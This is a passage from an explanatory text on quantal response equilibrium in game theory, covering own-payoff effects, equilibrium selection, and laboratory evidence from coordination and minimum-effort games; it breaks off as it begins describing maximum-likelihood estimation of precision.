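### Why Column's response can't cancel the effect

The supply-and-demand diagram has the probability of Right on the horizontal axis and the probability of Up on the vertical axis. Noisy responses turn Column's flat line and Row's step into curves. Column's curve slopes upwards through the point where both probabilities are one half, because Column plays Right more than half the time only if Right is worth more than Left, which requires Row to play Up more than half the time. Row's curve slopes downwards, because Up pays less when Column plays Right more often. Raising X shifts Row's curve upwards,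 since Up is now better at any given probability of Right. The new crossing is further up Column's curve, so both Up and Right become more frequent. Goeree and colleagues compare this to a rise in demand, which raises the price of a good unless supply is perfectly elastic, as it is when Column's line is flat in Nash equilibrium.

At a precision of 1, raising X from 4 to 9 would increase Row's probability of Up from 72% to 95% if Column kept playing Left 39% of the time. But Column reduces Left to 31%, which brings Row's probability of Up down to 89%. Column's response therefore undoes about a quarter of the initial increase.

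Column's response can't undo all of the increase in Up, because X affects Column only through Row's choices. If Row went back to playing Up 72% of the time, Left and Right would be worth the same to Column as before, and Column would go back to playing Left 39% of the time. But then Row would face the same behavior from Column as before with a larger prize for Up, and would play Up more than 72% of the time.

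Nothing in this reasoning depends on exponentials. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* proves the own-payoff effect for any smooth response functions in which an action's probability rises with its own expected payoff. For Ochs's payoffs the proof goes like this:

- Suppose X rises and Row's probability of Up falls or stays the same.
- Left, which is worth 1 − p, is then worth at least as much as before, and Right is worth no more than before. Column therefore plays Left at least as often.
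- Up, which is worth qX, is now worth strictly more, because X is higher and q hasn't fallen. Down, which is worth 1 − q, is worth no more than before.
- Row must therefore play Up more often, which contradicts the first line.

So Up becomes more frequent, and since this makes Left worth less, Left becomes less frequent. This holds as long as players choose an action more often when its payoff goes up, even if they don't choose the better action more often than the worse one. If they also favour the better action, Up is played more than half the time when X is more than 1, and less than half the time when X is less than 1. Goeree and Holt found Up below one half in their one-shot game with a prize of 44 cents, where X is less than 1.

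The argument doesn't apply to Nash equilibrium because a best response isn't a strictly increasing function. When Column is indifferent, playing Left with any probability is a best response, so Column can move from 20% to 10% without any change in Row's behaviour.

The proof assumes that people use the same response functions before and after X changes. If raising X also made players more careful, Row could play Up less often. For example, Row plays Up 72% of the time when precision is 1 and X is 4, but only 61% of the time when precision is 10 and X is 9. An experiment can therefore test the prediction only if there is some reason to think that precision is about the same in the games it compares, for example because the subjects come from the same pool and follow the same procedures.

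### Precision first raises the effect and then removes it

One might expect Row's probability of Up to move steadily from the coin toss at zero precision to the Nash value at infinite precision. Here both of those values are one half, and in between the probability rises and falls again:

| Precision | Up, X = 4 | Left, X = 4 | Up, X = 9 | Left, X = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
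| 0.5 | 66% | 46% | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% | 89% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 33% | 89% | 24% |
| 2 | 72% | 29% | 86% | 19% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% | 70% | 12% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% | 61% | 10% |
| 20 | 53% | 20% | 55% | 10% |
| Infinity | 50% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The peak is about 73% when X is 4 and just under 90% when X is 9. The probability of Left, by contrast, only falls in this table, from one half to its Nash value.

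At low precision, Column hardly responds to payoffs and plays Left almost half the time, so Up has a large advantage for Row. Higher precision makes Row respond more to that advantage. But it also makes Column respond more to how often Row plays Up, so Column plays Right more often, which reduces Up's advantage. Beyond the peak, this second effect is stronger.

Calculus makes the two forces visible. For a small increase in X, the rise in p per unit of X is

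λp(1 − p)q / [1 + 2λ²(X + 1)p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

The numerator is the direct effect, which is how Row's choices would change if Column didn't react, and the denominator is the factor by which Column's reaction reduces it. When λ is zero, the numerator is zero, so there is no effect. The numerator grows in proportion to λ but the denominator grows with its square, so the effect disappears again when λ is very large. For X = 4, the denominator is about 1.5 when λ is 1, so Column's reaction removes about a third of the direct effect. When λ is 10, the denominator is about 41, and the reaction removes nearly 98%.

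It is also possible to see exactly how Up gets back to one half. When X is above 1, Row plays Up more than half the time, so Up must have the higher expected payoff, and this requires q to be greater than 1/(X + 1). The second equilibrium equation can be rewritten as λ(2p − 1) = ln((1 − q)/q), and the right-hand side is less than ln(X) when q is above that value. It follows that

1/2 < p < 1/2 + ln(X)/(2λ).

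When X is 4 and precision is 20, p can't be above 0.535. As precision grows, this upper limit approaches one half, so p must approach one half too. Players would show almost no own-payoff effect if they were nearly perfect or chose almost at random, so the fairly large effects in the data require a moderate amount of noise.

The hump also means that the frequency of Up alone doesn't determine precision. With X at 4, Row plays Up about 63% of the time both at a precision of 5 and at a precision just under 0.4. Column's choices distinguish the two cases, because Column plays Left 22% of the time in the first and 48% in the second.

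In Ochs's game with X at 4, Row players moved further from one half between the first round and the forty-eighth, which seems odd for people gaining experience. A logit QRE produces this pattern if precision starts low and increases, because Up becomes more frequent until it peaks. This explanation is only rough. Row players increased their use of Up from 53% to 61%, which, before the peak, corresponds to a precision between about 0.1 and 0.3. At that precision, Column players should still have chosen Left nearly half the time, but they were already down to 37% in the first sixteen rounds.

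## Which outcome does the model predict in coordination games with two actions?

Ochs's game has exactly one logit QRE at each precision, but a coordination game usually has one near each of its Nash equilibria when precision is high. Predicting a single outcome then requires a rule for selecting among these QREs.

### Battle of the sexes

Osborne's two concert-goers want to go together but prefer different concerts. Suppose each can insist on their own favourite or concede. If exactly one of them concedes, that person gets 2 and the other gets 6. Otherwise they go to different concerts and get nothing:

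| | Concede | Insist |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |
| Insist | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

Economists call this game the battle of the sexes. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one player insists and the other concedes. Strangers who can't talk to each other can't settle who should concede, so the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which both concede with the same probability. If the other player concedes with probability p, conceding has an expected payoff of 2(1 − p) and insisting has an expected payoff of 6p. These are equal at p = 0.25, so in the only symmetric Nash equilibrium each player concedes with probability 0.25.

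Russell Cooper and colleagues ran this game in 1989 with randomly matched players who couldn't communicate. As Goeree and colleagues report, players conceded 37% of the time. A logit QRE with a precision of 0.4 predicts 39%.

When others concede 37% of the time, a player can expect to earn 2.22 by insisting and only 1.26 by conceding. But players earn more on average when everyone concedes this often than when everyone concedes at the lower Nash equilibrium rate. Two players who each concede 37% of the time coordinate in 47% of their meetings and earn 1.86 on average, compared with 37.5% and 1.50 at the Nash rate.

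The model predicts more conceding than the Nash equilibrium does because conceding becomes less attractive as others do more of it. If others concede 25% of the time, the Nash frequency, both actions have the same expected payoff, so a player with noisy responses would concede half the time. The Nash frequency therefore can't be a QRE. If others concede half the time, insisting has the higher expected payoff, so the player would concede less than half the time. A symmetric QRE must therefore lie between 25% and 50%, and lower precision moves it closer to 50%.

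The model can fit any frequency in that range with some value of precision, so a single result of 37% is a weak test. Goeree and colleagues use the same precision for a prisoner's dilemma that Cooper's group ran with the same matching procedure. In that game, two cooperators got 8 each and two defectors got 3.5 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. Defecting always pays more, yet players cooperated 20–25% of the time in the second half of the experiment. With a precision of 0.4, the logit QRE predicts 22%. Fitting two games with one value of precision is better evidence than fitting one game, though Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason for the same value to apply to other subjects and payment methods.

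### When one equilibrium is better for both

In the joint project from the first section, the players agree about which equilibrium is best. High effort instead of low is worth an extra pV − C to a player whose partner chooses high effort with probability p. Let V be 1 and C be 0.4. A symmetric logit QRE then solves

p = S(λ(p − 0.4)).

At a precision of 10, the model has three solutions, in which players choose high effort 2%, 33% and 99.7% of the time. These are close to the three Nash equilibria, in which players choose high effort 0%, 40% and 100% of the time.

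The middle solution is unlike the other two. Suppose players expect a frequency slightly different from 33%, respond to it, and then revise their expectations to match what happened:

| Round of revision | Starting from 30% | Starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 21% | 73% |
| 3 | 13% | 96% |
| 4 | 6% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 3% | 99.7% |

When players expect less effort than at the middle solution of 33%, effort becomes less attractive and falls further, and when they expect more, it rises further. Near 33%, each revision more than doubles the distance from it. Real people may adjust more slowly, but any group that moves towards its own quantal responses will drift away from 33%.

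This gives a reason to distrust the odd prediction that players choose high effort more often when it costs more. If C rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the probability of high effort rises from 33% to 42% in the middle QRE, much as it rises from 40% to 45% in the mixed Nash equilibrium. In the other two QRE it falls slightly, as common sense suggests. The middle QRE is more useful as a boundary, since groups that start above it end up at high effort and those that start below it at low effort. A higher cost raises this boundary, which makes high effort harder to reach.

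### Following the path from random play

McKelvey and Palfrey's path of logit equilibria starts from random play and, in almost every game, leads to a single Nash equilibrium as precision grows without limit. Economists call this path the principal branch and can use it to pick one Nash equilibrium out of several, which is known as equilibrium selection.

In *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, Zhang (2016) extended the result to a broad class of response functions. These functions must be sufficiently smooth, favour better actions, and approach best responses as the noise disappears.

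The table shows the principal branch of the effort game for two players and for three. With three players, the smallest effort still determines the result, so high effort gives a player a higher payoff only if both of the others choose it too. The expected advantage of high effort is therefore p² − 0.4.

| Precision | High effort, two players | High effort, three players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
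| 1 | 53% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 37% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 87% | 19% |
| 6 | 97% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 2% |
| Infinity | 100% | 0% |

Adding a third player changes the prediction from high effort to low effort, even though the cost and value of effort stay the same and the game still has both pure-strategy equilibria. The prediction depends on which action is best against players who choose each action half the time. With one such partner, high effort earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 more than low effort. With two, both partners choose high effort only a quarter of the time, so high effort earns 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 less than low effort.

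The path also can't cross one half later. If it did, players in the two-player game would choose high effort exactly half the time at some positive precision. But high effort would then have a higher expected payoff than low effort, so they would choose it more than half the time. In general, the path leads to high effort if C is less than V/2 for two players or V/4 for three, and the limit halves with each extra player.

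In the two-player game with V = 1 and C = 0.4, the only equilibrium at low precision has players choosing high effort more than half the time. The low-effort and middle equilibria exist only when precision is above about 6.9, so enough noise removes them. Goeree and colleagues write that with enough noise the game may have only one equilibrium, in which players choose high effort less than half the time. That is incorrect for these values, but it would fit a game in which effort costs more than half of what it is worth. It also fits the three-player game here, where the high-effort equilibrium exists only above a precision of about 5.3.

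The principal branch can be read as the path players follow as they gain experience. They begin by choosing almost at random, become more sensitive to payoffs as they play, and expect everyone else to do the same. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, supports this reading by noting that estimates of precision usually rise over the course of an experiment. But the outcome depends on where players start. In the three-player game at a precision of 10, the middle equilibrium is at 69% high effort. A group whose members already respond sharply to payoffs and expect 75% high effort would move up to the good equilibrium, even though the principal branch leads to the bad one.

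The path may also double back, so that precision falls for a while along it. That stretch can't describe players steadily gaining experience, because if their precision kept rising, they would have to jump to a different equilibrium.

### Does the path lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium?

Risk dominance is an older criterion, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988. For each pure-strategy equilibrium of a two-player game with two actions each, one multiplies the amounts the two players would lose by switching alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In the effort game, a player who switches alone from the high-effort equilibrium loses 0.6, and one who switches alone from the low-effort equilibrium loses 0.4. The products are 0.36 and 0.16, so high effort is risk dominant.

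In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher expected payoff against an opponent who plays each action half the time. The principal branch therefore leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium whenever one exists. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, showed that this does not hold for all coordination games with two players and two actions, contrary to Turocy's 2005 claim.

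A small example shows how the two criteria can disagree:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 8, 1 |

The products are 3 × 3 = 9 for A and 8 × 1 = 8 for B, so A is risk dominant. But the principal branch leads to B:

| Precision | Row plays B | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 53% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 88% |

Against an opponent who plays each action half the time, Column does better with A, and at first chooses it slightly more often. But Row has much more at stake, so Row comes to strongly favor B sooner than Column comes to favor A. Once Row plays B more than 75% of the time, B is also better for Column.

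Multiplying Column's payoffs by eight changes the predicted outcome. A then pays 3 to Row and 24 to Column, and B pays 8 to each. The Nash equilibria are unchanged, and A is still risk dominant, with a product of 72 against 64. The principal branch now leads to A because Column now responds first. As in Ochs's game, the result depends on the assumption that both roles have the same precision per unit of payoff. If an experimenter pays the two roles at different rates, that assumption can determine which equilibrium the model selects.

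The criteria agree in many games. Zhang proved, in effect, that the path leads to an equilibrium if both the sum and the product of its losses are larger than the other equilibrium's. This condition does not apply to the example, where A has the larger product but B has the larger sum, 9 against 6.

Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, reached the same condition by a different method. They considered every response function that is the same for both players, depends only on payoff differences and is unaffected by the names of the actions. For each game, they mapped all the choice probabilities that are a QRE under at least one such function. In some games, only one Nash equilibrium is connected to random play within this region, so any path from random play must lead to it. In every case where they could show this, that equilibrium is the risk-dominant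 one. In other games, the region connects random play to more than one Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't determine which one is selected.

A good rule of thumb for those games comes from Zhang and Hofbauer, who found that for one kind of noise, the path leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the losses. In the example, these sums are √3 + √3 = 3.46 for A and √8 + √1 = 3.83 for B. Calculations in Zhang's thesis show that the logit model and several other forms of noise give nearly the same dividing line.

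The method does not select an equilibrium in the battle of the sexes. With payoffs of 6 and 2, its principal branch splits into three at a precision of about 0.53, and the branches lead to all three Nash equilibria. Neither player has a reason to be the one who concedes, so the model cannot break the tie. Zhang found the same kind of split in every symmetric two-action game whose only symmetric equilibrium is mixed, which is a quarter of all symmetric two-action games. Requiring both players to behave alike, as in the comparison with Cooper's data, restores a unique prediction, the mixed equilibrium. That restriction makes sense for anonymous players with random opponents, but not for a couple who can learn to take turns.

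### Stag hunts with the same equilibria

Most experimental tests of these ideas use the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the equilibrium in which they hunt the stag, but hunting hare is safer.

In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001), Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John van Huyck compared three such games. Each row of the table gives a player's own payoffs. The last column is a logit QRE at a precision of 0.1, chosen only to illustrate the model:

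| Stag against stag | Stag against hare | Hare against stag | Hare against hare | Stag, logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 33% |
| 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 17% |
| 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 2% |

All three games have the same Nash equilibria. In each, a player should hunt the stag only if the other player does so with a probability above 80%, so hunting hare is risk dominant. The games differ in how much a player loses by making the wrong choice. Against an opponent who tosses a coin, the expected payoff from hare is higher than from stag by 4.5 in the first game, 7.5 in the second and 15 in the third.

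Neither Nash equilibrium nor risk dominance gives any reason for play to differ across the games. In a logit QRE, going from the first game to the third has the same effect as multiplying precision by 3⅓, so players should hunt the stag less often in the third. Play in the experiment differed in this direction, and was more likely to end up at the hare equilibrium when the incentive to choose the better action was larger.

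The difference in risk is another possible cause. Hunting hare pays 35 or 40 in the third game and 12 or 42 in the first, so the game with the larger incentive also had the safer alternative. A follow-up experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated the two by controlling how widely one action's payoffs range relative to the other's. Changing this relative riskiness while holding the incentive constant sharply affected how often players chose the risk-dominant action, but changing the incentive while holding relative riskiness constant had no effect.

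That result is a problem for the simple logit model. Only payoff differences between a player's own actions enter the formula, so two stag hunts with the same indifference point and the same incentive have the same logit equilibria, however risky the actions are. A model in which players dislike risk could accommodate the result. The follow-up did replicate the original experiment's finding that players with a larger incentive chose best responses more often and reacted more to earlier rounds. The increase in best responses fits the model well, since a larger incentive works like higher precision. The stronger reaction to earlier rounds suggests that a group's early history affects which outcome it reaches, and a single path from random play leaves out that history.

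### An option that nobody should choose

Goeree and Holt's 2001 collection of games includes a coordination game in which Column has a third action, S, that pays a safe 40 cents. Hilbe (2011), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, analyses it with these payoffs in cents:

| | H | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 180, 180 | 0, 0 | 0, 40 |
| L | 0, 0 | 90, 90 | x, 40 |

Column should never choose S, because tossing a coin between L and H earns at least 45 cents on average, whatever Row does. The value of x matters to Row only if Column chooses S, so it has no effect on the Nash equilibria. But in experiments, according to Hilbe, players favour the high-paying equilibrium when x is low enough, and a higher x can draw them away from it.

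A QRE can explain this because Column sometimes chooses S by mistake. If Column chose all three actions equally often, L would be worth 30 + x/3 to Row and H would be worth 60, so L would be better whenever x was above 90. As precision rises, Column chooses S less often and H more often, which leads Row to choose H more often again. Hilbe finds that at x = 160, Column's shift is large enough for the principal branch to end at the high-paying equilibrium.

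Hilbe then lists the safe option twice, as S1 and S2, with identical payoffs, and changes nothing else about the game. A Column player choosing at random would now take the safe option half the time instead of a third, which makes L more attractive to Row. At a precision of 0.01 for each cent, Row chooses H 55% of the time in the original game and 41% in the new one. The principal branch now ends at the low-paying equilibrium.

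Nor does the extra action have to be a copy. Zhang gives an example in which two players choose between actions 1 and 2, and the path leads both of them to action 1. Adding a third action that always pays less than action 2 makes the path lead to action 2:

| Own action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

In the original game, action 1 earns an average of 3.5 against a random opponent and action 2 earns 2.5. When a third action is added, action 1 earns 2.3 and action 2 earns 4, because action 2 does very well against opponents who choose action 3 by mistake. Zhang proved that in any symmetric two-player game, adding one suitable inferior action can make the path lead to any symmetric equilibrium in which a player who switched alone would earn strictly less.

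Hilbe proved that a theory can't avoid this kind of problem if its predictions change smoothly with payoffs and it never ranks a strictly inferior action as best. He concludes that such theories are useful for analysing a game that is already fully specified, but unsuitable for modelling a real situation where the analyst must decide what counts as a separate action. The problem matters less in the laboratory, where the experimenter shows every subject the same list of actions. Zhang also points out that the sensitivity is partly realistic, since Cooper and colleagues found in 1990 that inferior actions can affect which equilibrium people reach even when they are never part of the outcome. It is harder to believe that giving the safe option a second name would affect people as much as it affects the principal branch.

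## Does the cost of effort change what people do in minimum-effort games?

In the minimum-effort game, a harder version of the effort game, players choose from a range of efforts instead of just two. Each of n players earns the smallest effort in the group minus c times their own effort, where the unit cost c is between 0 and 1. Goeree and Holt let people choose any effort from 110 to 170, in cents. If two players both choose 170 and c is 0.25, each earns 170 − 42.5 = 127.5 cents. If both choose 110, each earns 82.5 cents.

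As in the two-action version, any effort level is a Nash equilibrium if all players choose it, whatever the effort cost c and the number of players. A player who raises effort one cent above the others' loses c cents. A player who lowers effort one cent below the others' saves c cents but reduces the minimum by one cent, for a net loss of 1 − c cents.

The sizes of the two losses do depend on cost. When c is 0.25, a player loses three times as much by going a cent too low as by going a cent too high. When c is 0.75, the loss from going too high is three times as large. This should matter a lot to players who make mistakes, though it makes no difference to players who never do.

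### How noise leaves a single equilibrium

With a continuous range of efforts, the logit formula gives a density, which describes how thickly choices are spread around each effort e:

f(e) = exp(λπ(e)) / ∫ exp(λπ(s)) ds

The integral covers all available efforts and makes the probabilities add up to one. The expected payoff π(e) is an average over the other players' efforts, which follow the same density f in equilibrium.

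Let F(e) be the probability that a player chooses e or less. An extra cent of effort raises the minimum only if all the other players have chosen more than e, so the expected payoff changes by

(1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − c

for each extra cent. The best effort is the one at which this equals zero. With two players and a cost of 0.25, that is the effort which the other player exceeds a quarter of the time, or the 75th percentile of what people choose.

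Suppose efforts are scattered around 140. At a cost of 0.25, the best effort is the 75th percentile of the others' efforts, so new choices cluster higher, which raises the 75th percentile again. Efforts keep rising until they bunch near the top of the range. At a cost of 0.75, the best effort is the 25th percentile, and efforts drift down. In a Nash equilibrium everybody chooses exactly the same effort, so there is no spread to start the drift.

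Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, proved that the game with a continuous range of effort levels has only one logit equilibrium at any given precision, although it has infinitely many Nash equilibria. In the logit equilibrium, raising the cost of effort or adding players increases the share of players whose effort falls below any given level. This uniqueness depends on the continuous range. Yi (1999) points out in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* that games with finitely many actions can have several logit equilibria, as the two-action effort game does at high precision.

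Group size matters because, in a group of n people who behave alike, each has the lowest effort with probability 1/n. On average, then, an extra cent of effort by one of them raises the minimum by 1/n cents and costs c. Integrating the equilibrium condition over the whole range turns this into an exact statement:

f(highest effort) − f(lowest effort) = λ(1/n − c)

If the number of players times the cost of effort (nc) is below 1, choices are denser at the top of the range than at the bottom, and the difference grows as noise falls. As noise vanishes, everyone chooses the highest effort if nc is below 1 and the lowest if nc is above 1, while two players with a cost of exactly 0.5 choose the midpoint of the range. The critical cost for three players is therefore 1/3, compared with 1/4 on the principal branch of the two-action game.

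### Stochastic potential

The condition on nc also comes out of a function called the potential:

V = smallest effort − c × (sum of all efforts)

When one player changes effort, V changes by the same amount as that player's own payoff, because the other players' costs stay the same. If everyone chooses the same effort e, V equals e(1 − nc), which is largest at the highest possible effort when nc is below 1 and at the lowest when nc is above 1.

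The potential includes the smallest effort once, while the group's total earnings include it once for each player. Total earnings come to ne(1 − c) when everyone chooses effort e, so they are always largest at the highest effort. With three players and a cost of 0.5, each player's incentives push the group towards the lowest effort, even though all of them would earn more at the highest.

To allow for noise, Anderson and colleagues use a stochastic potential, which is the expected value of V plus 1/λ times the sum of the players' entropies. A player's entropy is −∫ f(e) ln f(e) de. A logit response maximizes one player's expected payoff plus 1/λ times that player's entropy. Since V moves with each player's payoff, densities that maximize the stochastic potential are logit responses to one another. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the equilibrium with the largest potential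 is the risk-dominant one, so Goeree and Holt present maximizing potential as a way to extend risk dominance to games with many actions.

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, showed that players can reach the logit equilibrium by simple trial and error, without calculating entropies. In their model, players keep changing their efforts in the direction that raises expected payoff, faster where the payoff is steeper, and normally distributed shocks disturb every move. The shocks spread efforts out, while the responses to payoffs concentrate them. These effects balance when f′(e) = λπ′(e)f(e), an equation whose solution is the logit density. Stochastic potential never falls during this process, so if a game has only one logit equilibrium, play converges to it from any starting point.

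### Large groups and pairs

The best-known experiment on this game is older than quantal response equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, gave people seven effort levels. Yi and Goeree and Holt summarize what happened:

| Group | Cost c | nc | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 0.5 | about 7 | over three quarters at the lowest effort by the last round |
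| 14 to 16 people | 0 | 0 | 96% at the highest effort by the last round |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 0.5 | 1 | no clear trend, median effort of 5 |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | 0.5 | 1 | 90% at the highest effort by the last round |

The large groups moved to the effort levels that the logit equilibrium predicts, but groups following much cruder rules would have done the same. When effort is free, the highest effort can never earn less than any other, so a theory of mistakes isn't needed to explain why people chose it. And if 15 people pick among seven levels at random, there is a 90% chance that at least one picks the lowest. Anyone who then matches the previous round's minimum will also choose the lowest level, whether effort costs 5% or 95% of what it is worth.

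In pairs, nc is exactly 1, and the low-noise logit prediction is the middle level, 4. People with changing partners chose a median of 5, which is close to that. The model makes the same prediction for fixed pairs, but there it is badly wrong. It covers only a single round, so it leaves out that someone with a permanent partner can choose a high effort for a few rounds and wait for the partner to follow.

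### Changing only the cost

Goeree and Holt designed a cleaner test, with effort costs of 0.25 and 0.75, which lie on either side of the critical value for pairs. They ran three sessions at each cost. Each session had ten students, who played with a randomly drawn partner in each of ten periods. They chose an effort range of 110 to 170 so that no round number would stand out as an obvious one to coordinate on, and they gave no numerical examples in the instructions for the same reason.

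In the first period, cost made no detectable difference. Average effort in every session was near 140, the middle of the range, and the choices looked much like random draws from it. By the fifth period the two treatments had clearly separated, with effort rising when it was cheap and falling when it was expensive. These are the averages for the last three periods, in cents, with standard deviations in brackets:

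| Cost | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | All sessions | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 151 (10) | 166 (5) | 159 (12) | 159 (11) | 154 (12) |
| 0.75 | 131 (11) | 112 (5) | 135 (11) | 126 (14) | 126 (12) |

Average effort ended higher in all three low-cost sessions than in any of the three high-cost sessions. If cost had no effect, that would happen by chance one time in twenty. Because people in the same session influence one another, the sixty students provide less evidence than sixty independent participants would. But the 33-cent gap in effort is more than half the range students could choose from.

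The logit figures use an error parameter of 7.4 cents, or a precision of about 0.135 for payoffs measured in cents. At that precision, players choose an effort with an expected payoff 7.4 cents lower than another's about 37% as often. Goeree and Holt estimated the parameter from the same three periods, so the last column shows how well the model fits those data rather than how well it forecasts. The data could still have contradicted the model, because at any precision it puts the averages for costs of 0.25 and 0.75 equally far from 140, on opposite sides, and the parameter sets only the distance. The observed averages were 19 cents above and 14 below.

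Goeree and Holt ran two further sessions of twenty periods to check whether efforts would move to 110 or 170 over more than ten periods. Average effort did not tend to move towards either end of the range after the sixth or seventh period.

### Predictions for other games

A better test is to keep the precision from these pairs and predict behaviour in games that played no part in estimating it. Goeree and Holt did this for groups of three, first with the minimum-effort game and then with a version in which the middle of the three efforts replaces the smallest. The observed figures for the median game are averages over the last three periods:

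| Game | Cost | Logit prediction | Observed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of three | 0.1 | 154 | stuck at the upper limit after period 7 |
| Minimum of three | 0.5 | 129 | quite close to the prediction |
| Median of three | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Median of three | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 (two sessions) |
| Median of three | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The model predicts the order correctly in both games, but behaviour at the extreme costs was more extreme than predicted. In the median game with a cost of 0.4, the model also predicts that choices bunch near both ends of the range, a pattern that an average would hide. About two thirds of the final choices were within ten cents of either end.

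Marc Knez and Colin Camerer reported in 1994 that coordination got worse as groups grew, with the biggest drop between two players and three. They suggested that beliefs become harder to form when each person has to consider what the others believe about one another. But effort in their games cost 0.5, so adding the third player also raised nc from 1 to 1.5. At Goeree and Holt's precision, the logit average at that cost is 140 for two players and 129 for three, and it never falls below about 124 however large the group becomes. The model therefore also predicts the biggest drop when the third player is added. It predicts high effort from three players when the cost is low enough, as in the three-person session with a cost of 0.1. High effort in a group of three is hard to explain if three players are simply too many to coordinate.

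Goeree and Holt's 2001 collection of one-shot games includes a two-person minimum-effort game with the same range of efforts. Iyer, Reyes and Killingback (2014) report in *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* that choices were concentrated near 170 when the cost was low, while most people chose the bottom of the range when it was high. These players had no earlier rounds to learn from, so they must have responded to the cost itself or to how they expected it to affect others. This does not fit easily with the repeated experiment, where first-period choices were about the same at both costs. It remains unclear whether people foresee the effect of cost or learn it through play.

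### Groups that stay where they started

The logit equilibrium predicts the same distribution of efforts for every group facing the same cost, but efforts in the three high-cost sessions ended at 131, 112 and 135. In the session that ended at 112, efforts were already more extreme in the first three periods. Goeree and Holt think that its members became more pessimistic about one another, and they acknowledge that an equilibrium model can't capture this. Pooling the sessions makes the fit look better than it is. The pooled standard deviation of 14 is close to the predicted 12, but part of it comes from differences between sessions. Within the lowest session, the spread was only 5.

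The logit model fails in a different way for the three-person group that stayed at the highest effort, 170. The model always predicts some spread around the most common effort, but choices in that group stopped varying. Raising the precision would bring the prediction closer to 170 but would make it too extreme for the pairs.

History matters even more in a related experiment that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1991. Each player's payoff rose with the group's median effort and fell with the square of the distance between the player's own effort and the median. In all twelve sessions, the median stayed at its first-round level. Yi worked out the logit equilibrium for payoffs of this form with a continuous range of efforts, and found that as noise vanishes, the equilibrium always approaches the highest effort, even when the minimum replaces the median. This happens because the penalty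 is squared. Overshooting by a small amount d lowers the player's payoff in proportion to d², while the possible gain from lifting the group is proportional to d, so when d is small enough, the player does better by aiming slightly high.

This prediction is wrong for the 1991 median games, though people in those games could change their choices only in large steps, for which the squared penalty is not small. A later experiment with 101 effort levels gave a different result. Payoffs depended on the second-lowest effort in groups of seven, so two people choosing low effort were enough to lower everyone's payoff, yet two of the ten groups converged towards the highest effort. Yi thinks a logit model that uses the actual steps between choices might explain most of these results, but did not test this.

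### Learning rules that also respond to cost

Theories other than quantal response equilibrium have also been used to explain who coordinates and who doesn't. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, argued that uncertainty about what others will do drives the results, and that an adaptive account based on evolutionary game theory closely predicts which equilibria people reach.

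Many simple learning rules can't explain the effect of cost. Players who choose the best response to the effort they last observed will match it, whatever the cost. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* shows that the player with the lower effort in a pair always earns more, so if players imitate whoever earned more, everyone ends up at the lowest effort, again whatever the cost. But in Goeree and Holt's low-cost sessions, effort went up.

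Iyer and colleagues derive the cost effect from a rule that does include errors. In their model, players sometimes misjudge an opponent's effort or fail to carry out their own choice exactly, and the population gradually moves towards whatever effort pays slightly better. When two players choose nearly the same effort, errors make each equally likely to be the lower one, so a little more effort raises the minimum half the time. Effort therefore rises when the cost is below 0.5 and falls when it is above 0.5, the same threshold as in the logit model. They present their approach as simpler than noisy learning models, and say nobody has shown that the equilibria of those models are stable. The claim about stability is incorrect for the minimum-effort game, because Anderson and colleagues proved it for that game in 2004.

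The two accounts predict different final efforts. In the evolutionary model, everyone's effort keeps moving until it reaches the top or bottom of the range. In a logit equilibrium, efforts remain spread out, with an average somewhere between the two ends. The twenty-period sessions support the logit account because effort levelled off well inside the range, but the three-person group that settled at the upper limit supports the evolutionary model.

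## How is the model fitted to data, and how close were the first fits?

Researchers can't observe a player's precision directly, so they infer it from the choices people made, as Goeree and Holt did to estimate an error parameter of 7.4 cents. McKelvey and Palfrey established this approach in 1995 when they used maximum likelihood to fit the model to data from earlier experiments. This standard statistical method picks the parameter value that makes the observed choices most probable.

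### Searching for the best precision

For a logit QRE, the method works as follows:

- Choose a precision and solve for the equilibrium, which gives a probability for every action.
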